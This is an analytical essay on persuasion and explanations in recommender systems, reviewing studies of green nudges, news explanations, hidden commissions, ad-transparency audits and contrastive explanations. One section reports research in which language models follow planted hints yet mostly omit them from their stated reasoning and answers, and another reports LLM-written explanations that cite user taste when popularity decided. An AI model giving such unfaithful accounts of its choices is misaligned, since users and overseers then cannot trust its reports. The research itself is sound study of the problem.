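Kamenica and Gentzkow list several things that can hold a persuader to a rule, including legal duties, reputation and tests that the receiver can watch. In laboratory experiments that Frechette presented, persuaders learned to exploit commitment and receivers learned to respond to it. A recommender system is a rule that the operator fixes before the user arrives, so the model fits it well in that respect. But most users don't know the rule, and the operator can change it overnight.

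The shop can sell to at most 60% of these people if they are rational. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating would bring the shop more. Rational buyers can't lose on average by listening, because they could always ignore the advice. If the shop sold to 70%, more than half of the purchases would be mistakes and the average gain would be −0.1. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that limited rationality may be the reason when persuasion systematically harms people. Buyers who trust silence too much would be one example.

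Independent information lets buyers keep some of the value. If a review site exposed a third of the wrong recommendations, buyers' average gain would rise from 0 to 0.1, at least until the seller adjusted its rule.

### Persuasion for a good cause

These sellers all want a sale. A designer might instead want people to buy greener products or read about more varied subjects, and might think it right to use explanations to encourage them. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such explanations work.

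In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, 529 participants said what they wanted in an instant coffee or a Vienna hotel and ranked those wishes by importance. The system then offered each person four options that met their most important wishes equally well. Only two had a verified environmental feature, such as recyclable packaging or an eco-certificate. Participants did not see the real brands, prices or customer ratings. An LLM wrote a two-sentence explanation for every option, and the wording for the greener options differed between four groups of participants.

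| How the explanation treated the environmental feature | Example for coffee | Chose a greener option |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out | (only the match with the user's taste) | 51% |
| Stated it plainly | "it uses post-consumer recycled packaging" | 54% |
| Stressed its benefit | "you also help reduce landfill waste" | 69% |
| Said that others chose it | "Customers browsing similar full-bodied blends have also widely chosen this product" | 67% |

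Stating the fact plainly made no significant difference. Compared with the plain version, stressing the benefit multiplied the odds of a greener choice by 2.21 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 3.73), and saying that others had chosen the product multiplied them by 1.75 (1.05 to 2.93). The second interval only just excludes 1, the value for no effect. The pattern was the same for coffee and hotels.

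The choices were hypothetical, which may well have made it easier to pick the greener option. All three groups whose text mentioned the environment also saw a badge on the greener options, and in a pilot the text had markedly weaker effects without one. The badge can't account for the differences among those three groups, but an explanation without it would probably have less effect.

The researchers treat the 54% as a sign that information isn't enough to change behaviour, but it could also be a sign that the information worked. Participants in that group rated the explanations as more useful for choosing than the baseline group did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. Perhaps they noted that the packaging was recyclable and decided it didn't matter much to them. Someone who wants explanations to support judgement has no reason to count that as a failure.

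Satisfaction with the choice was about equal in all four groups, and stressing the benefit made choosing feel easier, by 0.84 points. The nudges therefore had no visible downside for participants. But a downside was unlikely to appear in this experiment, because all four options matched equally well and participants saw no prices. In a shop where the greener coffee costs a third more, buyers persuaded by the same sentence would have to pay the difference.

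The second study, *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders* (Forstner, Starke and Trattner, 2026), tried to overcome a strong preference in experiments with 150 and 200 adults in the United States. Participants named their favourite and least favourite categories of news, then chose between two recommended articles, one from each category. They did this in one round of hard news, such as politics, and one round of soft news, such as sport.

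The less appealing article usually came with one of five explanations, each aimed at a common reason for avoiding news or at the article's popularity. They said that the article:

- had been fact-checked;
- came recommended by 82% of readers of the participant's age and region;
- kept to the key points;
- focused on solutions;
- was trending.

Participants chose the less appealing article 22.3% of the time in the first experiment and 28.8% in the second. They chose it most often when they saw the line about similar readers, at 28.6% and 34.4%, but no explanation differed significantly from the baseline. The second experiment had only about 67 choices for each condition, which puts the margin of error around that 34.4% at roughly 11 percentage points, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

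Forstner and colleagues put more weight on attention. In the first experiment, each extra point participants gave an explanation for "grabbing" their attention was associated with roughly double the odds of choosing the article. But participants gave these ratings after choosing, and those who already liked the look of the article may have paid more attention to everything about it, so the result doesn't show that brighter lettering would help.

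The studies are consistent with the idea that an explanation can sway a choice between options a person likes about equally but can't do much against a firm preference. They differ in too many other ways to establish it. If this is true, it limits the harm a well-meant nudge can do, since someone who is nearly indifferent has little to lose. The harm could be greater when people are indifferent only because they haven't heard about an important difference, such as the price.

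### Whose goal, and by what means?

People who think that a recommender should only support judgement can point out that a user who asks for a hotel wants help with their own aims, so an operator that steers them towards another aim has changed the task without asking. The same techniques, such as stressing a benefit or mentioning other guests, could fill the hotel that pays the highest commission just as well as the one with an eco-certificate, and users can't tell from the text which aim it serves. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* itself warns of covert steering and cites evidence that nudges in recommender systems can lower users' opinion of the system and their intention to keep using it.

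One argument for persuasion is that a two-sentence explanation has to leave out nearly everything, so what it mentions influences the choice anyway. A hotel description that mentions the pool but not the energy use has this effect, and a news feed built to maximise clicks already steers people towards what they know. Many people also neglect some of their aims when they shop, and a timely reminder may help them act on those aims. Forstner and colleagues add that the public has an interest too, because people who avoid news are less politically active. Defenders of nudges also stress that users can still choose any option.

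That last argument is weak, because telling shoppers that 12,000 buyers rate a vacuum cleaner 4.6 out of 5 also leaves them free to choose another model. The argument about omission is stronger, but it supports including the environmental facts more than it supports wording them to persuade.

Whether the user shares the goal matters a great deal. If someone tells a shopping assistant that they want to cut waste, recyclable packaging is part of what makes a coffee suit them, and an explanation that highlights it helps them judge. If only the operator or the wider public wants less waste, the user is being asked to give something up for others. That may be a fair request, but the user needs to be able to recognise it as one. The coffee and hotel study adjusted its results for participants' environmental values, and the nudges still had an effect. This doesn't show whether the people whose choices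 changed were the ones who would have welcomed it. Finding out would require comparing the effect among people with strong and weak environmental values.

Philosophers mostly distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works, not by how good its purpose is. Rational persuasion offers people reasons they can assess for themselves. Accounts of manipulation vary. Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulator considers inappropriate, for example by getting the person to believe a falsehood or give a trivial fact too much weight. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online services, emphasise hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide.

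On either account, the plain sentence about recycled packaging is rational persuasion. A sentence that stresses the benefit is harder to classify. "You also help reduce landfill waste" gives a real reason, but one jar of coffee makes very little difference, and the sentence might persuade by making that difference feel larger. According to one hotel explanation, a certificate helps preserve "the planet for generations to come", which seems to overstate the effect of a night in Vienna.

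The claims about other customers fail more clearly. The prompt gave the LLM the user's preferences and the product's features, but no data on what anyone had bought, and the products had invented brand names. The researchers found that 99.2% of the explanations were supported, but they checked only the environmental claims. In the news study, the researchers assigned explanations at random, so an article could carry the line about 82% of similar readers whether or not such readers existed. Researchers often use inventions like these in experiments to isolate the effect of a sentence. In a working shop or news app they would be lies, so they wouldn't count as rational persuasion even in a good cause.

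The seller who recommends a product to 60% of people passes both philosophers' tests. Buyers know the seller's rule, believe only what the evidence supports and could refuse, yet on average they gain nothing. So ruling out manipulation protects people from deception but doesn't ensure that advice helps them.

An operator with a public-spirited goal could state it openly: "We favour hotels with eco-certificates, and you can turn this off." Some laboratory studies suggest that nudges often keep working after people learn of them. The coffee and hotel studies did not test whether this holds for explanations and leave the question to future work. Experiments on disclosing a commercial interest point to further problems.

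## Do the stated criteria match the real ones?

Guests can't check an operator's claim that "We favour hotels with eco-certificates" by looking at the hotels, because the claim is about the operator's own ranking. They would need to know which factors counted, how much each counted, where the data came from and what change would have produced a different result. "Because you watched *Heat*" gives one factor and its source, but not how much the film counted or what the system would have suggested otherwise.

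### A true reason that didn't decide

Suppose a shop scores vacuum cleaners from 0 to 1 on price (cheaper machines score higher), battery life and repairability. It weights these 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so machine B gets

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72

The shop earns a commission on machine C, so it adds a bonus of 0.1 to C's score and doesn't tell customers.

| Machine | Price | Battery | Repairability | Score | Score with bonus |
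|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

C comes last on the three stated criteria and wins anyway. The shop's explanation is "Long battery life and easy to repair". That is true of C, but it is just about as true of B, so it gives customers almost no reason to buy one and not the other. Subtracting B's score from C's, factor by factor, shows what put C ahead:

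C − B = −0.10 (price) + 0.03 (battery) + 0.00 (repairability) + 0.10 (commission) = 0.03

Without the commission, C would lose to B by 0.07.

A breakdown of C's own score would make the commission easy to miss, because it contributes only 0.10, compared with 0.27 for battery life, 0.20 for price and 0.18 for repairability. A page that lists the "top three reasons" would omit the commission even if nobody meant to hide it.

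Battery life did play a part in the recommendation, which gives the shop a partial defence. If C's battery score had been below 0.8, C would have lost even with the bonus. But customers who read the explanation will assume that C won on the stated criteria, when it came last on them. Customers who could see every weight, score and total could redo the sum, get 0.65 for C and notice that 0.10 of its total was unexplained.

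### How to compute the reasons

Researchers call an explanation local if it covers a single result and global if it covers the whole system. "Price counts for 50%, battery life for 30% and repairability for 20%" is a global explanation, though an incomplete one in this shop. The subtraction above is a local explanation.

When a system adds up weighted factors, its global and local explanations both come directly from the formula. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) used a research paper recommender that gives a weight to each of 15,000 words and phrases. Its global explanation lists the terms with the highest weights. Its local explanation multiplies each term's weight by a measure of how prominent and distinctive the term is in the recommended paper, then shows the two to four terms with the largest products.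 Even a heavily weighted term adds nothing to the score of a paper that never uses it.

The most accurate local explanations repeated the same few terms, which gave users little to adjust, so the designers added some randomness. This made the explanations slightly less faithful but gave users more control. In a study of 30 computer scientists, those who saw both kinds of explanation were more confident that they could say how the system should improve. That difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, and a second study of 30 people found no significant difference in how well participants spotted bad recommendations.

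There isn't much evidence that it helps people to see both a global account of how a system ranks items and an explanation of a particular result. The logical case for showing both is stronger, because users can't learn from a global account, like OpenAI's help page on shopping, why a particular item came first. TikTok's page for video creators, for instance, attributes its suggested searches to a "variety of factors" and names two, users' comments and what people search for after watching. *TikTok Search Recommendations* (2025) judges this explanation inadequate.

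Many systems have no readable weights. Researchers can instead feed such a system slightly altered versions of one case, record how the output changes and fit a simple model to the results. LIME and SHAP are well-known examples of this approach. These methods can only find factors that the researchers think to vary. Someone who altered C's price, battery life and repairability would recover the three weights correctly, but the commission would stay constant and so would not appear as a reason.

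For systems that learn from a user's past ratings, the natural question is which ratings mattered. One answer is to delete a rating, retrain the system and see how far the prediction moves:

influence of a rating = prediction with all ratings − prediction without that rating

Bilgic and Mooney's book study included explanations of this type. Suppose a system predicts that a user will give a heist film 4.4 stars. Without the user's five-star rating for *Heat*, the prediction falls to 3.9, so that rating has an influence of 0.5. "Because you loved *Heat*" then describes part of the calculation and is also a plausible guess about the user's taste.

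Computing influence scores by retraining a large system once for every rating takes a lot of computation. The scores also mislead when ratings overlap. If the user gave five stars to three very similar heist films, deleting any one of those ratings changes little because the other two provide similar information, so all three look unimportant.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change, ideally a small one, that would have led to a different result. Several are usually true at once. For example, "B would have won if C's commission bonus had been below 0.07" and "B would have won if C's battery score had been below 0.8" are both correct. A shop that does not want to disclose its commission can show only the second. Customers may find counterfactuals more useful if they can act on them. For example, if they raised the weight on price to 0.6 and lowered the others to 0.25 and 0.15, A would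 win despite the bonus.

*Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends videos to students and shows how closely each one matches the concepts they marked as not understood. The system uses these same scores to choose the videos. The designers dropped explanations of how the scores are calculated because most users in earlier tests had found them too technical or unnecessary. That is reasonable for most students, but a sceptical student would need those explanations to check the system.

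### When a language model writes the reason

An LLM can write a convincing reason without any of these calculations. Oshchepkov and Tommasel tested this with music and films in *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2026). Two of their three recommenders were personalised, one based on similar users and the other on hidden patterns in past behaviour. The third recommended the most popular items to everyone.

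For each recommendation, the researchers produced one explanation from a fixed template and four from an LLM, each with different instructions. The templates for popular items mentioned their broad appeal, which was the only reason they were recommended. The LLM's instructions also said that these items came from overall trends, but three of the four versions of the instructions added the user's profile, favourite artists or genres, and recent choices. The same LLM scored every explanation from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, transparency, satisfaction and accuracy.

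For the popular items, the templates' scores averaged 1.93 for music and 2.34 for films. The LLM's explanations averaged between 4.03 and 4.18 when it had the user's details, close to the 4.15 to 4.51 that the same instructions produced for personalised recommendations. But the popularity list was much less accurate. About 13% of its top ten tracks appeared in the listening data that the researchers had held back, compared with 31% and 37% for the other two recommenders. The templates' scores partly reflected this difference in quality, which almost disappeared in the scores for the LLM's explanations.

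For music, the template that truthfully cited popularity scored 1.01 out of 5 for transparency, almost the lowest mark possible, while the LLM's stories about the user's taste scored between 3.40 and 3.71. The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation. Its "accuracy" score measured whether the explanation fitted the user's known preferences, and none of the four scores measured whether the stated reason matched the method that chose the item.

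No people took part, and the model scored its own explanations, so the study doesn't show that shoppers would be misled by them. In *From latent factors to language*, however, human participants also rated less faithful explanations as slightly more transparent. Oshchepkov and Tommasel point out that designers could use an LLM to add good explanations to simple or opaque recommenders, and they warn of "overpersuasion". Adding explanations this way carries that risk because an explanation that reads equally well whatever the system did is a justification and can't help anyone recognize a bad system.

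### Changing one factor at a time

The way to test a stated reason is to change a factor and see whether the choice and the reason change together. If the shop removes the commission, the winner changes from C to B, but the explanation "Long battery life and easy to repair" could stay the same. This suggests that the explanation leaves something out. If an explanation stresses a factor that can change a lot without affecting the choice, it probably overstates that factor.

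Researchers have applied this idea to the reasoning that LLMs write out before they answer. They give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025.

When hints swayed their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. These models mentioned the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer, doing so 35.5%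 of the time.

Those rates count the model's working notes, which many users never read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) separates the notes from the final answer in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint.

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Notes and answer | 32.4% |
| Notes only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

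Someone who read only the answers would have found a sign of the hint about a third of the time. None of 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B contained one.

The 55.4% figure needs careful interpretation because Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "source" and "leaked", and notes that run to thousands of words have more chances to contain one. A brief answer to a multiple-choice question may not give any reasons, true or false. The method of counting also matters, since *Lie to Me* reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The hints concerned exam answers rather than commissions, but later experiments on what drives shopping agents' choices test the commercial case directly.

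Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran an experiment closer to the vacuum cleaner example. They trained two OpenAI models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights for five attributes, and the training data contained only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it was using, and in separate conversations asked the model to state them.

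The stated and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o, which leaves about 70% of the variation in the estimated weights unexplained, and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the models learned these preferences, their reports were little better than chance, so the trained models weren't relying on common sense. Additional training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75, even for characters whose weights were not in those examples.

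A model can choose well and still describe its reasons badly. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a different model in the same way and tested it at two points. At the first, the weights it was using correlated at 0.82 with the ones it was supposed to learn, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By the second, those figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. A shopper would have been fairly happy with either version's picks and could not have told that the first version's reports were inaccurate.

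Atkinson and colleagues could distinguish accurate reports from inaccurate ones by examining the models' internals. They estimated how much each part of a model's training adjustments contributed to making choices and to reporting on them. In 32 pairs of models, the two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 when the reports were accurate and 0.08 when they were not. A report can match a model's choices by luck, but overlap between the patterns is evidence that the report comes from the same source as the choice. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a customer or consumer group usually won't have.

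Outsiders can still test the predictions an explanation implies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. Suppose the shop adds a machine D that costs the same as C, is just as easy to repair and has a perfect battery score, but pays no commission. Anyone who believed the shop's explanation would expect D to win, but it scores 0.68 and loses to C.

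Another approach is to ask a model what edit to the question would change its answer, then make that edit and see whether the answer changes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures faithfulness this way and also checks how small the edit is. The second check matters because a model could always pass the first by proposing to rewrite the whole question.

Noise affects all such tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change an LLM's output, and argues that a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. A tester would have to run each version of the prompt many times. If an assistant picks C in 70% of runs when its instructions mention a commission and in 68% when they don't, the commission probably didn't influence its choice.

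### Auditing "Why am I seeing this?"

Outsiders can test a company's explanations by becoming one of its advertisers, even though they can't switch off the commissions it earns. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements and aimed them at volunteers whose browsers recorded the "Why am I seeing this?" notices. The researchers had set the targeting criteria themselves, so they knew which criteria the notices should list. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer.

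In 79 campaigns they targeted people by two or three attributes at once, and every notice showed only one of them. When the attributes were of the same type, the one shown was always the most common. An advertiser who wanted people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would appear to want people interested in video games. A rarer attribute would be more informative because it better explains why this user saw the advertisement and most others didn't.

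The rule also gives advertisers a way to hide a targeting criterion. An article in The Conversation about the audit explains that an advertiser targeting people with incomes below $20,000 could add "interested in Facebook" as a second criterion. This addition would exclude almost nobody, but the notice would probably show it instead of the income criterion.

Some notices suggested criteria the researchers hadn't used. In 65 campaigns they chose no location, yet every notice said that the advertiser might want to reach people in or near a particular place, apparently the user's current location. When a campaign used an attribute from Acxiom, a company that sells personal data, the notice named Acxiom but not the attribute.

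Andreou and colleagues examined what advertisers had asked for, but not the auction in which Facebook matches advertisements to users. That omission has become more serious. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) reports that Facebook's owner, Meta, now encourages advertisers to let its AI find the audience, so an advertiser may specify almost nothing. A notice that lists only the advertiser's choices can then be accurate and still leave out nearly everything that determined who saw the advertisement.

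Castleman and Korolova collected 3,868 advertisements from 201 Facebook users in early 2024. For 67% of the ads for local services or events, the notices listed only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States. The researchers couldn't confirm that AI targeting was the cause, because the notices don't show whether an advertiser used it.

They also tested Facebook's "See less" setting, with which Facebook promises that users' requests will affect what they see. Some participants, chosen at random, used it to reduce advertisements about parenting or weight control. It made no significant difference, and the researchers call it ineffective. That conclusion may be too harsh, because each person shared at most 22 advertisements and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. For parenting, the average share of related advertisements fell from 16% to 14% among people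 who used the setting and rose from 13% to 19% among those who didn't.

Auditors can also pose as users. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, ran automated TikTok accounts and compared the app's explanations with what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok's explanations for 34% of the videos recommended to it included "You commented on similar videos". That explanation was false, whereas Facebook's notices were mostly incomplete or hedged.

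Platforms change their systems often, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that many audit findings are hard to reproduce and hold only for a short time. The 2018 results may therefore not describe Facebook's notices today. *When 'For You' Isn't for You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that marking TikTok videos "Not Interested" reduces unwanted topics, although the option is hard to find. When the test accounts stopped marking videos on a topic, it came back and dominated many of their feeds again.

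## How should the rejected alternatives be shown?

A shop can state its criteria honestly and still leave customers unable to judge its choice, because they can't see the alternatives it rejected. Someone who asks "why this one?" usually has another option in mind and means "why this one rather than that one?". *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) calls the chosen option the fact and the other one the foil. A contrastive explanation compares the two and needs to cover only their differences. If a customer is holding a cheaper machine, for example, the explanation should cover the price.

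A true explanation can mislead by leaving out the relevant alternative. Suppose a customer asks a shop for a quiet cordless vacuum cleaner under $250. The shop recommends the Finch because it is "quiet for the price, with a 40-minute battery", which is true. The table shows the Finch and five other machines, all invented.

| Machine | Price | Noise | Battery | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
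| Finch | $220 | 68 dB | 40 min | Recommended |
| Swift | $240 | 68 dB | 35 min | Shown as the runner-up |
| Heron | $150 | 72 dB | 40 min | Ranked ninth |
| Wren | $230 | 69 dB | 35 min | Ranked fourteenth; the only one with a sealed dust filter |
| Robin | $255 | 62 dB | 45 min | Removed by the price limit |
| Lark | $210 | 66 dB | 45 min | Not sold by this shop |

The Lark is cheaper and quieter than the Finch and runs longer. On these criteria, a customer who knew about the Lark would have no reason to buy the Finch.

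### Where options disappear

The shop is unlikely to advertise a machine it doesn't sell, but it can say which machines it considered: "We compared the 42 cordless machines we stock." Customers then know a better one may exist elsewhere.

The price filter excluded the Robin. But people who type "under $250" may mean "about $250", and some would gladly go $5 over for a machine that is 6 decibels quieter than the Finch. The shop could list the Robin separately as a near miss. It could also abuse near misses to push products that customers have ruled out, so it needs a rule for when to show one. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) deals with this problem in AI systems that plan trips. It uses pairs of travel plans in which one plan goes outside the traveller's original request. Some of these exceptions offer a worthwhile trade-off, and the study's simulated traveller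 accepts them. Others are decoys, whose only advantage is something that the traveller's profile lists as unimportant, and the simulated traveller refuses them.

The Heron was on the site all along, but few people scroll down to ninth place. The Wren is worse than the Finch on price, noise and battery, but someone with a dust allergy might want it most, and the shop never asked about allergies. Pu and Chen, in *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces*, assume that people are unlikely to have stated all their preferences early in a search. Chen (2020), in *User-Centric Design and Evaluation of Explanation for Recommendation*, cites research in which people noticed some of their preferences only when a suggestion violated them. The shop could ask more questions, but showing varied alternatives can also bring out these preferences. For example, a customer who sees "sealed filter" beside one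 machine may remember the allergy.

People seldom think of the missing alternatives themselves. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested a display of the analyses that an AI agent could have run on some data but didn't. When asked what they would try next, only six participants named a specific alternative variable or model. Participants reported a higher mental load after viewing the alternatives, but two-thirds preferred the version that showed them.

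### Designs for comparing options

A comparison table shows every machine's figures on the same criteria, so customers can decide how much each criterion matters and see where a figure is missing. Whoever makes the table still chooses which machines and criteria to include, even if a user has asked a chatbot for a neutral table. Tables also get big quickly, with 60 cells for six machines and ten criteria.

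Trade-off explanations do some of the reading for the customer. In Pu and Chen's 2006 design, the best match stands at the top, and the other products appear in groups according to what the customer would gain and lose by switching. One of their headings describes laptops with "a lower price and faster processor speed, but heavier weight". The software builds the groups in four steps:

1. It compares each product with the top one and marks every attribute as better or worse.
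2. It looks for combinations of up to three marks that many products share. Each combination is a possible group.
3. It drops a group if another is plainly better. "Cheaper, but noisier and heavier" loses to "cheaper and lighter, but noisier".
4. It selects up to four groups and sorts the products in each by how much they gain relative to what they lose.

To choose the groups after the first, the software scores each candidate:

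score = average gain relative to loss × difference from the groups already chosen

The multiplication keeps out a group that offers a good trade but nearly repeats one already on the screen.

Chen reports a study in which 72 people looked for cameras and laptops using both this layout and a ranked list with "why" notes. They rated the grouped layout higher for competence (3.31 against 2.75) and their intention to return (3.27 against 2.67), and lower for effort (2.54 against 3.1). These ratings are opinions, and the design's stated purpose was to build trust.

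In an eye-tracking study of 21 people, half of those who saw a list settled on a product, compared with 71% and 100% of those who saw two versions of the grouped layout. With so few people, those percentages could easily change in a repeat of the study. But in all three layouts, at least three quarters of the selections were items that the system had not put first.

Chen also reports that some tools that let users reply to a suggestion with requests such as "similar, but cheaper" improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 57%. But users of these tools could change the recommendations as well as read about them.

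A shop can instead name one runner-up and say why it ranked lower. *Why This, Not That?* (Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that learn from a user's history. Its method looks for the smallest set of past items whose removal would reverse the order of two recommendations. The explanation might be "The Finch came above the Heron because you bought earplugs and a white-noise machine. Without those, the Heron would have come first." Anyone with access to the system can check whether the explanation is faithful by deleting the two purchases and running the system again. The researchers trained the method on pairs made up of the top item and another from the top ten, so it was not built to explain the Robin, which never reached the ranking. They tested it on data, not with users.

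In *Comparative Explanations*, Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025) put reasons for and against two options in a small grid. In their study of only five experts choosing between candidate solutions to a design problem, those with the grid reached good solutions faster.

In the largest of these experiments, by Buçinca and colleagues, 628 people picked the best of seven exercises for fictitious characters. An AI gave the right answer 71% of the time. One group read why the AI's choice suited the character. Another read why it was better than the answer a layperson would probably give, which the researchers predicted from other people's choices. Everyone also did five tasks without help before and after.

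People who had read the contrastive explanations got 47% of the later tasks right, compared with 39% for those who had read about one option and 32% for those who had no AI. So the comparisons taught people something about exercise. While the AI was helping, however, the two groups that read explanations were about equally accurate (56% and 58%). Seeing two options made people feel freer to choose, but both groups followed the AI's wrong suggestions 58% of the time.

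The experiment's design may explain that. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was also wrong, and Buçinca and colleagues describe the foil as an even worse choice. Participants compared two poor options and took the better one.

### Choosing a short, fair set

A shop could produce the same effect on purpose. The Swift costs $20 more than the Finch, makes the same noise and has a shorter battery life. Including it makes the Finch look like a bargain but gives no information about the Heron, which costs $70 less. Marketing researchers call a product like the Swift a decoy. Varasteh and colleagues note that changing the set of alternatives can by itself change what people prefer. Sellers have a reason to try this, since many shopping aids are the kind of tool that MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* describes, which helps buyers choose but also steers them on the seller's behalf.

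One defence is to drop every dominated option. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Finch dominates the Swift, so the Swift is dropped. The Heron stays because it is cheaper, and the Robin, which is quieter, also stays if the shop relaxes the price limit.

The rule has two weaknesses. It also removes the Wren, because the sealed filter isn't one of the criteria, so customers need a way to add a criterion and run the comparison again. And it removes fewer machines as the number of criteria grows. If the qualities of 100 machines were unrelated to one another, about 5 would remain with two criteria, 14 with three and 44 with five, and the shop would still have to pick a few of those.

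A fair selection would include the closest rival under the customer's own weights, plus the options that would win if the customer cared more about something else. Here, those are the Heron for someone who cares most about price and the Robin for someone who cares most about noise. The shop should also set its selection rule before it knows which product the rule will favour, and publish it. Even then, a customer can't tell from three accurate rows whether the shop left out a fourth. An outsider with the full catalogue could check by applying the published rule.

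### Evidence instead of a verdict

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to contrastive explanations even when the alternatives are fair. These explanations compare everything with the recommended option and present only the evidence that supports it and counts against the others. A customer torn between the Heron and the Robin gets reasons for choosing the Finch over each, but no comparison of the two. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, calls this approach "recommend and defend".

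Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", narrows the options to the plausible ones and then gives evidence for and against whichever one the user wants to examine. It can also compare any two options, and it need not recommend anything. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven conditions and leaves the decision to the doctor. For one condition, it lists the lesion's colour and scarring as evidence in favour, and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against.

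Miller compares the two approaches to two friends. Bluster always gives an opinion and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, since people may like the idea of Prudence more than the work it requires of them. Miller recommends Prudence's approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and concedes that users may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations.

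Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three answers but wasn't told which one the AI favoured.

| | AI's answer with evidence | Evidence on all three answers |
|---|---|---|
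| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 17.8% | 24.4% |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw all the evidence also gave better estimates of how likely each answer was. Their average Brier score, which measures the squared error of such estimates, was 0.27 against 0.29 (lower is better). But evidence can mislead. For one house, the right answer was "high", but all the evidence favoured "medium", and everyone in a follow-up group who saw it chose "medium".

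The AI in this experiment was wrong about half the houses, by design, which favours any method that weakens its influence. Withholding the answer cut agreement with wrong advice by 20.6 percentage points and raised disagreement with right advice by 6.6. If those figures held for a better AI, the gain and the loss would balance when it was right 76% of the time:

0.76 × 6.6 ≈ 0.24 × 20.6

Above that level, people would do better with the recommendation. The calculation is biased in favor of Miller's idea, because it counts everyone who rejected a wrong answer as having found the right one.

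Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used an AI that was right about 15 of 20 people, close to that balance, and found no significant benefit from offering evidence for and against. The 375 participants estimated whether four people earned more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, and those who saw only a recommendation had the best, 0.17, but the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Only 63% of those who had to click for the evidence opened it in every round. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the AI's accuracy caused the different results.

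Both tasks also have a right answer that is the same for everyone, but the best vacuum cleaner depends on the buyer, who knows things about their flat and carpet that the system doesn't. Evidence for and against may therefore be more useful in shopping than in these experiments, but neither experiment tested that.

### Why people prefer the good points

Shops have an obvious reason to leave out drawbacks, and users may not prefer explanations that include them. In the film study *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, one-sided explanations, which gave three good points, scored higher than two-sided ones, which gave two good points and a drawback. The table shows the average ratings out of 5.

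| | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Transparency | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Effectiveness | 3.44 | 3.18 |

These ratings are a poor guide to people's choices, because the researchers told participants to judge the style and clarity of the explanation, not the film or whether it suited them. "Effectiveness" measured whether participants agreed that the information was enough to assess the film. The transparency score is even odder, because the sample explanations claimed that a film's features matched those of films the participant had watched, but the study used no viewing histories, so there was no selection process to understand.

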